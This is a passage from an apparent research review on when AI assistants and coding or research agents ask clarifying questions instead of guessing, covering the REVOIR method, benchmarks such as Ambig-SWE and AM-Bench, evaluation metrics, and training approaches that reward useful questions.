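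4. The model also drafts a reply using its current guesses and scores it. If the user can correct a wrong reply, the model simulates the corrections and adds the expected value of a second attempt. The total is the value of acting.
5. The system asks the best question if asking has the higher value. Otherwise it sends the reply. After the user responds, it starts again.

To estimate the chance of a correction, REVOIR subtracts the largest weight from 1. If R is the expected score of the current draft, R′ the expected score after a correction, C the cost of the correction and w_max the largest weight, the value of acting is

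$$V_{\text{act}} \approx R + (1 - w_{\max})(R' - C).$$

Suppose two guesses have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a correct reply scores 1, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1. Asking has an expected score of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the reply is final, acting on the likelier guess has an expected score of only 0.7, so REVOIR asks. If the user can correct the reply, the expected score of acting rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so REVOIR acts.

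Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of questions with several possible meanings. One question is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which could be Edmund Gwenn in the 1947 film or Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. A simulated user had one meaning in mind, and another language model scored the final answer from 0 to 1.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. In the one-sample method, known as ReAct, the model reasons briefly and then either asks or answers. The voting method generates several such samples at each turn, takes a majority vote on whether to ask or answer, and has a judge pick the best sample of the winning type. The information-gain method is a variant of REVOIR whose goal is certainty about the user's meaning instead of a good answer. REVOIR and the information-gain method do not penalize messages within a word limit,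 and the table gives results for the shortest and longest limits.

| Method | Questions, final reply | Score, final reply | Questions and corrections, correctable reply | Score, correctable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| One sample | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| REVOIR, shortest limit | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, longest limit | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
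| Information gain, shortest limit | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, longest limit | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Vote over 5 samples | 5.3 | 0.545 | 6.5 | 0.562 |
| Vote over 10 samples | 5.0 | 0.553 | 6.8 | 0.560 |
| Vote over 15 samples | 5.3 | 0.548 | 6.5 | 0.568 |
| Vote over 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 | 7.2 | 0.552 |

With this model, the interactive methods had similar scores, so REVOIR's main advantage was taking less of the user's time. With the shortest limit, it scored almost as well as the one-sample method while using about half as many questions or corrections. With the larger models Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR beat the one-sample and voting methods when the reply was final, though the information-gain method scored slightly higher by asking more questions. When users could correct the reply, REVOIR outscored all of these methods.

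When users could correct it, REVOIR asked about half as many questions at every word limit, and the total number of questions and corrections fell at every limit except the shortest. The one-sample and voting methods asked more questions than they did without corrections, even though their instructions allowed the model to answer sooner and rely on corrections.

Real users may correct a system less often than these simulated ones. Nine people read a sample of the conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 answers, but on only 8 of the 18 it had rejected. They accepted the other ten, although six of those conflicted with the meaning they were supposed to have in mind. REVOIR's estimate of the chance of a correction doesn't account for mistakes the user doesn't notice.

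### More samples and more reasoning

The voting method combines resampling with about five questions per conversation, so it tests whether more samples help a system decide when to ask and what to say. Increasing the number of samples gave no consistent gain. When the reply was final, the score rose with 10 samples, fell with 15 and rose again with 20. When users could correct the reply, 20 samples gave the lowest score of the four sample counts.

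Voting also used more tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) than REVOIR. A vote over 20 samples used about 74,000 tokens per conversation and one over 10 samples used 34,000, while REVOIR used between 11,000 and 22,000. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that voting beat REVOIR at its medium and high limits only by using up to two to four times as many tokens. But REVOIR still used far more tokens than a single sample per turn, which used 2,600 and scored 0.541.

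This fits the information argument, because every sample at a given turn comes from the same conversation. The experiment doesn't include voting without questions, so it can't show how much of the score came from the extra samples and how much from the user's answers.

More reasoning didn't replace questions either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, using the one-sample method. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its accuracy rose only slightly and unevenly. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer, not to check its interpretation of the request.

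Zhao and colleagues found the opposite with another model, gpt-oss-120b. It looked at the second matching record in under 10% of runs at low effort and over 90% at high effort. At high effort, it also rarely acted when two records matched. One likely reason for the difference is that the search results revealed the second record, while a question about Santa gives no sign that there are several films. Extra reasoning may help a model follow up a warning it has received, without making it look for ambiguity on its own.

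An assistant can avoid choosing between asking and acting by covering several readings in one reply. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite outscored all the interactive methods when it answered immediately with some reasoning. It often listed several possibilities, including five actors for the question about Santa. The scoring didn't penalise length, so it didn't account for the user's effort in finding the right answer. An agent that has to cancel one reservation can't cover several readings at once.

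### Planning breakfast for different users

The second test of REVOIR used ADAPT, a benchmark in which an assistant prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen. Each simulated user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. All methods used Llama-3.1-70B.

| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions |
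|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| Reflection-DPO, trained to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Told all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when given other users' complete preference profiles as examples. Reflection-DPO, the best model trained specifically to ask questions, satisfied about 44% and asked about five times as many questions. For familiar users, REVOIR's examples also included the user's own profile, so the results for new users are the fairer comparison. Without examples, REVOIR's lead was about 7 percentage points.

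Much of the gain came from how REVOIR represented its guesses. The best version estimated the probability of each preference separately. Another version used the same rule for asking but weighed complete profiles against one another, and without examples it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as the one-sample method. Calculating the value of information therefore works well only if the system's guesses include something close to what the user wants.

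REVOIR stopped after about two questions even though each one carried almost no penalty. With examples, it still scored 7 to 10 points below a model that knew all the preferences. The "always ask" result shows that asking constantly doesn't close this gap, but some better-chosen questions might have.

### Looking one question ahead

REVOIR may stop asking too early because it assumes that it will act after the next answer. It therefore undervalues questions whose answers are useful only in combination with others. In Tang and colleagues' task with two vehicles, for example, one missing fact is a limit of 25 minutes per ride. Learning this limit is worth nothing to an agent that has only the records, but it is worth 0.141 to one that already knows the other missing facts.

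A system that looks only one question ahead can stop asking too soon. Suppose a request leaves two matters open, each with two equally likely options, and the result is worth 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.25. One answer raises this to 0.5, but if each question subtracts 0.3 from the value, the net is only 0.2, so the system acts without asking. Asking both questions would have given a net value of 0.4.

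Looking further ahead takes much more computation. With five questions and five guesses, REVOIR simulates 25 answers before each decision. Looking two questions ahead in the same way would take another 625. Treating two closely related questions as a single candidate and sending them in one message takes less computation.

Both experiments used simulated users, and REVOIR also used its own simulations of them to make decisions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested how REVOIR performs when users behave differently from its internal model. They had the simulated user brush off 20% of clarification attempts with replies that the model didn't include, such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's accuracy held up well. People can differ from the model in other ways, such as by misunderstanding a question or changing their minds after they see the result.

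## What asking recovers in tests of current systems

Several benchmarks measure how much worse existing assistants and agents perform when a request is incomplete, and how much of that loss they recover by asking questions.

### Three conditions

Most of these tests follow the same steps:

1. Researchers take tasks that have a complete description and a reliable check, such as hidden tests.
2. They delete or blur some of the details.
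3. They give the complete description to a simulated user, who answers the system's questions.
4. They measure how often the system succeeds on the incomplete request without questions (H), on the incomplete request with questions (I), and on the complete request (F).

The incomplete request costs the system F − H, and questions bring back I − H. The share of the lost performance that questions recover is therefore

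$$R = \frac{I - H}{F - H}.$$

Suppose an agent solves 23% of tasks when it gets an incomplete request and asks no questions, 40% when it asks questions, and 50% when the request is complete. Asking recovers 17 of the 27 percentage points lost to the incomplete request, or 63%. A paper could also report this result as a 74% improvement (40 compared with 23) or as 80% of full performance (40 compared with 50). The 80% figure overstates the benefit of asking, because the agent already reaches 46% of full performance without it.

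Fang and colleagues added a fourth condition to ClarifyCodeBench, in which the model received all the right questions with their answers. Models then did almost as well as with the complete request. They therefore seem to miss information in a real conversation mostly because they don't ask for it.

### Repairing software

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from Python projects. GPT-4o shortened each report to a summary too vague to act on. It also played the user, answering questions from the original report and saying it didn't have the information if the report didn't contain it. The prompt required agents to ask questions, because otherwise they almost never did.

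All six models solved significantly more problems when they asked questions than when they didn't, but significantly fewer than with the complete report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full performance, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These figures divide the score with questions by the score with the complete report, so they are higher than the share of the loss that questions recovered.

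The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, information the complete report didn't always include. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems for which it obtained file locations and 38% of the others. The gap was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4, at 67% and 61%, probably because it is better at finding the files itself.

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested a system with two agents on incomplete versions of the same benchmark. One agent edits the code, while the other watches the work for signs of missing information. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post that summarises the paper, gives these results for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

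| Condition | Problems solved | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, no questions | 54.8% | 0% |
| Incomplete, one agent that can ask | 61.2% | 41% |
| Incomplete, two agents | 69.4% | 94% |
| Complete | 70.4% | – |

The two-agent system asked about 68.8% of the problems, with an average of 3.06 questions for each. If the test used all 500 problems, which fits the percentages, it asked about 344 and solved 227 of them, while the agent that couldn't ask solved 153. It solved 120 of the other 156 without asking, and the agent that couldn't ask solved 121. So it mostly asked about the problems on which guessing worked badly.

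By the same calculation, the system asked roughly 1,050 questions and solved 73 more problems, or about 14 questions for each additional solution. If each question takes the user two minutes, each additional solution takes about 29 minutes of the user's time. That is worthwhile for a bug that would take a developer half a day to fix, but not for a small script.

More questions didn't necessarily help. With Kimi K2.6, the system also solved 69.4% of the problems, but it asked questions on 87% of them and averaged 8.71 questions per task.

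A system can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. In the tests in *CONTRA*, the Ask-or-Assume method often missed necessary questions on ClarifyCodeBench problems. One likely reason is that an agent repairing software can find some details in the code and can learn several facts from one general question, whereas ClarifyCodeBench supplies an answer only if the question matches a deleted detail. It answers any other question by saying that the matter is not ambiguous, which may mislead a model into treating the point as clear even when its question was sensible.

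### Skill at coding and skill at asking

The 419 incomplete problems in ClarifyCodeBench have 690 missing details in total. Fang and colleagues score a model's questions with the *turn-discounted key question rate*, which gives more credit for asking about a missing detail early. If the model asks n questions, K details are missing, and h_i is 1 when question i covers a new missing detail and 0 otherwise, the score is

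$$\text{TKQR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

If two details are missing and the model asks one irrelevant question and then two good ones, it scores 1.13/1.63, or 0.69. But a model that asks one good question and stops scores 1, even if two other details are still missing. Evaluators who use this score should also report the share of missing details that the questions covered.

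| Model | Complete request | Incomplete, able to ask | Questions per problem | Question score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 27.2% | 1.26 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 29.8% | 2.22 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 27.7% | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 38.2% | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 50.0% | 34.3% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 39.1% | 1.54 | 0.30 |
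| GPT-5, with reasoning | 52.5% | 41.1% | 0.70 | 0.21 |

Coding skill doesn't predict skill at asking questions in these results. The correlation between the success rate on complete requests and the question score is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven rows. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* reports a similarly weak correlation, 0.32, between single-turn and multi-turn results in *ClarEval* (2026), another benchmark of ambiguous programming requests. A builder who chooses a model by its coding score should therefore also test how well it asks questions.

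Most models asked too few questions. The average problem had 1.65 missing details, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked roughly one question for every three or four problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than enough questions, but many weren't about the missing details.

Fang and colleagues conclude that performance falls sharply as the number of missing details grows. The best model asked the right question in 30% of problems with one missing detail, but no model asked both right questions in more than 8% of problems with two. This drop could occur even if each detail were no harder to notice when two are missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash found a single missing detail 27% of the time, so if it found each of two details independently at that rate, it would find both about 7% of the time. It found both in 8% of cases.

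How often models asked also depended on the type of missing detail. Several models usually asked about units or the number of decimal places, but no model asked about more than 12.5% of missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie.

Some of the failures that Fang and colleagues attribute to ambiguity look more like execution errors. In one problem about a stack of 100 cards, the researchers deleted a sentence stating that the stack always has at least one card. The model's program started with an empty stack and crashed, although the request still specified 100 cards. Another problem asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. After the researchers removed an example, the model produced a palindrome that wasn't the shortest, although the request still included the word "shortest". Resampling might have fixed either program without a question. The lost performance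 F − H can therefore include execution errors that became more likely when the researchers removed a helpful reminder.

### Omissions that matter and omissions that don't

In LHAW, Pu and colleagues test whether a deleted detail matters by running agents several times without it. They call an omission *outcome-critical* if every run fails, *divergent* if some runs succeed but the results vary, and *benign* if the agents reliably fill the gap. They discard deletions that create a different but complete task. For example, removing the age range from a request for users aged 18 to 34 leaves "Find me all users", which is a clear request for a different set of users.

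The table shows results for 100 incomplete requests based on MCP-Atlas tasks. Each figure is the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | No questions | With questions | Complete | Share recovered | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 100% | 48% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 100% | 55% | 97% |
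| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 87% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 93% | 43% | 50% |

With the same number of attempts and a perfect selector in both conditions, asking added between 21 and 32 points.

The size of the loss depends on which omissions and tasks Pu and colleagues chose. They used 50 outcome-critical omissions, 30 divergent ones and 20 benign ones, so it isn't surprising that agents that asked no questions failed on slightly more than half the tasks. The three scores of 100% occur because the researchers kept only tasks those three models had already solved. On a fresh run the models would probably have failed a few, so questions may have recovered somewhat more of the true loss than the table shows.

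The same models behaved differently on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a question in 11% of its attempts and solved 79% of the incomplete tasks whether or not it could ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% without questions to 91% with them, higher than its 88% on the complete tasks. Asking can recover more than 100% of the performance lost to missing information because of chance, and because some complete tasks had more than one incomplete version.

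Pu and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 how busy the user was. The gain is the increase in the share of checkpoints the agent passed on each task, averaged across tasks.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other tasks | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

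The 62 extra questions between the first two rows came with 6.6 more points, while the next 80 came with only 2.3. A builder can use such comparisons to judge when more questions are no longer worth the user's time.

### Goals, context and constraints

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests which kinds of information agents most need. It uses six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks, with the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. One task is to count the lines in a file. When the goal is ambiguous, the user asks for a suitable summary, and when it is missing, the user names the file without saying what to do with it.

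Five models each ran every version three times in each of four *harnesses* (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory), for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent completed the task and obeyed all the constraints in the original request.

Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate what answers would have achieved, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete request. If C is 1 for a run with a question and 0 otherwise, J is the observed result, and F is that average, the estimate is

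$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)J + CF.$$

| Request | Completed | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% | 13% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% | 38% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% | 14% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% | 17% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% | 7% |
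| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 4% |

Missing constraints are the clearest case in which more attempts don't help. Agents completed the work in 77.5% of the 2,880 runs with a missing constraint, but every completed run broke a rule that had been removed from the request, such as a ban on reading a protected file. The agents rarely asked about such rules because nothing in the work stopped them from continuing. Builders can't rely on agents to ask either, so it is safer to have the tools block forbidden actions.

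The estimated gain was much larger for missing goals than for ambiguous ones, perhaps because an agent notices more easily that it has no goal than that its goal has two meanings. Pu and colleagues saw a similar pattern. When they replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail could prompt them to ask.

Agents guessing from an ambiguous context also used 69% more tokens than they did with the complete request, probably because they had to find and compare several possible sources.

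The estimates probably exaggerate how much answers would help, because they assume that the user restores every missing detail. Also, agents that stopped to ask usually failed the task because nobody replied, though they would sometimes have succeeded by guessing.

How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs on incomplete requests, compared with averages of 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. NullClaw's observed success rate was 2.3 points lower than that of Codex, another harness, but its estimated success rate if questions were answered was 6.4 points higher. A benchmark that never answers questions can therefore rank the better system lower.

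### The missing comparison at equal cost

None of these benchmarks gives resampling and asking the same budget, but the AM-Bench results allow a rough comparison. On the incomplete requests, agents succeeded in 19.7% of runs on average. At least one of three runs succeeded in 30.7% of cases, while a single run with answers to the agent's questions would have succeeded in an estimated 28.6%.

Three attempts with a perfect selector added about 11 points, and answers to the agents' questions added about 9, although the agents asked in only about 14% of runs. But the three attempts used about three times the computation, and the answers would have taken the user's time. Both figures also rest on optimistic assumptions.

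A fair test would give asking and resampling the same number of tokens, including those used to choose questions. The selector for resampling would have no access to the hidden tests, and the researchers would report the user's time separately. They would also need to test a third system that splits its tokens between questions and extra attempts, since asking and resampling fix different failures.

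### Research reports that answer a different question

Deep research agents search the web and write long reports with citations, so an agent that misreads a question can waste a lot of work before the user notices. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first looked at what people leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks and rewrote their questions when the answers disappointed them. In 176 cases the final question contained information that the original lacked: a limit such as a period or population in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

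Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and scored the reports against what the complete question required. The table shows results on the ResearchQA benchmark after they removed all such information.

| Agent | Score, complete | Score, incomplete | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
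| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The reports showed little sign that anything was wrong. For the two agents that cite their sources, the citations supported the claims about as often as before. In one example, the complete question was about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu's report was mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, but checking the citations would not have revealed the misreading.

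In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness that the question was incomplete. This is weak evidence that stating assumptions makes a report worse, because agents probably state them when a question is especially vague, so these may have been the harder cases. The scores also leave out the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that the user can see and correct it. No condition had a user answer questions, so the study measures the loss but not how much of it asking would recover.

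### How current the results are

The oldest models in these tests are GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, and the newest are GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3, in AM-Bench. All the major developers have since released newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

Some benchmarks have results for newer models. Edwards and Schuster tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas Ambig-SWE had used Sonnet 4. *CONTRA* tested GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on ClarifyCodeBench, and the Ask2Decide planning tasks included GPT-6.1 Sol. All of these models still failed to ask about many of the facts they needed. Newer models may complete more tasks without being much better at asking, so a builder should measure task completion and asking separately for each new model.

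### Judging a system in use

A builder can judge a system's questions with four measurements.

| Measurement | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Needless questions | Give the system complete requests and count how often it asks |
| Missed questions | Delete one important detail from each request and count how often the system asks about it |
| Performance recovered per question | Divide the gain in successful tasks by the number of questions |
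| Results with real users | Compare results, corrections and total time with and without questions |

The first two need to be considered together, because a system can score perfectly on one by always asking and on the other by never asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured both by giving each model a mix of complete and incomplete problem reports. They tried three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. The table shows the prompt with which each model was most accurate.

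| Model | Asked about a complete report | Failed to ask about an incomplete one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 24% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 6% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% |

The value of a low rate of needless questions depends on how common incomplete requests are. If one request in five were incomplete, 87% of the requests Claude Sonnet 4 asked about would be incomplete, compared with 49% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Both figures may be lower in practice, because the incomplete reports in this test were short summaries that looked very different from the originals.

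An evaluator also has to decide what counts as a question. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates clarification from refusal, postponement and empty output. All four avoid a wrong action, but only clarification can lead to the right one.

A model can ask poor questions and still answer correctly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues point out that on MediQ, a medical benchmark, one model with 30 billion parameters answers 60% to 70% of cases correctly from the incomplete request. They therefore also measure whether the model has collected enough information to determine the answer, which they call *final sufficiency*. A system that answers correctly without enough information has guessed, and its guess may be wrong for the next user.

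None of the benchmarks in this group had people answer the questions, so builders have to make the last measurement with their own users. For low-risk tasks, a builder could turn questions off in a random sample of conversations and compare the outcomes. Someone should check a sample of the results against what the users wanted, because counting how many results users accept isn't enough. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted more faulty recommendations after answering questions.

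### Signs of failure

A system over-asks when it asks questions whose answers are already in the request or the files. In Ambig-SWE, Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.02 questions on average when the prompt forced it to ask, while Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.03 and obtained almost as much information. Claude explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 asked about details of the code that the person reporting a problem often wouldn't know. If users frequently reply "I don't know" or "you decide", the system is probably asking the wrong person or about something that doesn't matter.

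Under-asking is harder to spot, because a confident result doesn't show that a question was needed. *ClarEval* gives the example of a request to "organize" some items. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and in which order, while CodeLlama-70B sorted them by ID without asking. In real use, the clearest sign is a user correcting something the system never raised. A system that always starts work after one question may also be under-asking. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that, in logic problems with two missing facts, models underestimated how many were missing over four times as often as they overestimated it.

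A system can usually recover from a poor first question. For 12 of 14 models, conversations that began with an irrelevant question followed by a useful one yielded enough information almost as often as those that began with a useful one, within 5 percentage points. A system that asks one poor question should therefore keep asking instead of giving up.

A system can also ignore the answers it gets. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked where the relevant files were, was told, and then searched the whole project again. It solved 52% of the problems where it had file locations and 55% of the others. Other signs that a system has ignored an answer are a repeated question or a result that contradicts something the user said.

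A builder can tell bad questions from ignored answers by giving the finished conversation to a different model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues did this with 20 Questions, and stronger models identified the target more often from the same questions and answers. If another model succeeds, the original system had the information and failed to use it. The questions missed something the task required if every model fails on the conversation but succeeds on the complete request.

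## Training models to ask useful questions

Many models that can carry out a complete request still ask too few questions when a request is incomplete. Several research groups suspect that ordinary training teaches models not to ask, and have tried to change that training.

### Why ordinary training can discourage questions

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example replies. In preference training, people or other models compare replies to the same prompt, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that the raters see only the next reply. A clarifying question looks less complete than a guess because its benefit comes later. Zhang, Knox and Choi speculate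 that this is why models rarely ask.

Scoring a model on completed tasks can have the same effect. Suppose a model guesses the user's meaning correctly 30% of the time, and training scores only its first reply. A guess then scores 0.3 on average and a question scores 0, even if the user's answer would have raised the chance of success to 90%.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provided code immediately, but the code also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another reply asked about the details first. A model judging helpfulness rated the first reply higher. Both replies scored zero on a measure based on the finished solution, the first because its code was wrong and the second because it contained no solution.

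In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found that 13.77% of preferred replies in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, contained a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. They also trained a small Mistral model on UltraFeedback and had it play the supporter in emotional-support conversations. As preference training continued, its clarifying and follow-up questions matched those of human supporters less and less. Supervised fine-tuning had no measurable effect on this match.

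These results support the conjecture but don't prove it. UltraFeedback's preferences are synthetic, so they don't show what human raters prefer, and the count includes questions that aren't clarifying questions. Models trained on human preferences also used an average of 7% or 12% fewer questions and acknowledgements, depending on the training algorithm. But clarifying questions alone made up less than 1% of the Mistral model's messages both before and after preference training, too few to show whether it asked them less often.

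### Judging a question by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi change what the preference labels measure. Their method works on factual questions that people may interpret differently:

1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Simulated users, each with a different answer in mind, reply to every clarifying question.
3. The model answers each user.
4. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. The direct answer's score is the share of users it suits.
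5. The model learns to prefer replies with higher scores. A tie goes to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

If half the users mean American football and half mean soccer, a direct answer scores at most 0.5, while a question that separates the two groups can score 1.

The table shows F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, comparing each system's answers with those the users expected. In the second row, the system sampled 20 answers and returned as many of the most common ones as there were expected answers.

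| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Most common of 20 samples | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Always ask, supervised fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, single-reply preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, preferences from simulated turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Sampling made almost no difference, even though the system could deliver several answers at once. For all three models, preferences based on later turns gave better results than preferences based on a single reply.

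Some of the gain probably depends on the simulated users. With Llama 3, the best method raised the score from 19.2 to 31.7 on ambiguous questions, but also from 31.2 to 42.9 on questions with only one expected answer. Resolving ambiguity can't explain much of the second gain. The simulated users knew the answer they wanted, whereas a person who asks a factual question usually doesn't. The researchers discarded replies that stated the answer, but the remaining replies could still contain hints.

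The method was also better at teaching models what to ask than when to ask. A Llama 2 version that could choose between asking and answering asked for clarification on about 56% of the questions and scored 24.3. When the choice was random but the model asked equally often, it scored 23.4.

An earlier method, described by Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) in *STaR-GATE*, scores questions by how much they help to produce an ideal reply. In one task, a user asks which wine goes best with steak. GPT-4 sees a profile of the user and writes an ideal reply g. The model being trained doesn't see the profile, so it holds ten short conversations with a simulated user who does. The method keeps the conversation s that makes the ideal reply most probable for the task t,

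$$s^\star = \arg\max_s \log p(g \mid t, s),$$

then trains the model on that conversation and repeats the process. After two rounds, the model's replies beat those of the original model on 72% of tasks. Training on the questions alone made the model worse at answering, so Andukuri and colleagues also trained it on its own final replies.

### Scoring whole conversations

CollabLLM extends the idea to longer conversations. For each candidate reply, it simulates the next few turns and scores the whole conversation t against the user's goal g:

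$$R(t, g) = \text{task score} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}, 1) + \text{engagement score}.$$

The second term penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A language model judges engagement. For the request to split a text file into words, this reward strongly favoured the reply that asked a question first, because the simulation included the better program that followed.

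Wu, Galley and colleagues report that the method improved task performance by a relative 18.5% on average over the best baseline. Compared with a model that had only been told to ask questions, it raised the success rate from 11.0% to 13.0% on programming tasks and from 12.5% to 16.5% on mathematics.

They also tested whether a model trained on programming conversations could recognise ambiguous questions about a text. It asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Training therefore roughly tripled both the ambiguities it found and its needless interruptions. If one question in five were ambiguous, about a third of its clarifying questions would be useful, much the same as before training.

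In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original. Some participants complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. A model instructed to ask questions, but given no extra training, took longer than both the trained model and the original, and one participant wrote that it "asked me the same questions over and over."

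### Examples of unclear programming tasks

A developer can also teach a model to ask by giving it examples to imitate. *ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning on complete programming tasks probably teaches models to write code whatever the request. Shaikh and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning had no measurable effect, which doesn't back this claim, though their finding concerns emotional support rather than code.

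Wu, Khaku and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to make problems from APPS ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and to write suitable clarifying questions. They then trained models on a mixture of these examples and ordinary problems with solutions. Including the ordinary problems matters because a model trained only on unclear tasks could learn to ask a question every time.

One test problem describes a function that returns true if there are "two distinct elements in the list that", and stops there. The original model, DeepSeek Coder, wrote a program that checks for repeated elements. The trained version noted that the description was incomplete and asked for the rest. Across the experiments, training raised the rate at which models asked questions by up to about 40 percentage points and the rate of good questions by about 30, and the models kept their ability to write code.

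This training is simpler than simulating conversations, but it rewards a model for asking questions like Gemini's, whether or not the answers would improve the program. *Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) uses a similar approach but adds a separate small classifier to decide whether to ask. Students rated its questions as more precise than a standard model's in 68% of comparisons. A language model wrote the requests they read, so the study doesn't show whether the questions would have helped the students with their own work.

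### Rewarding the recovery of hidden details

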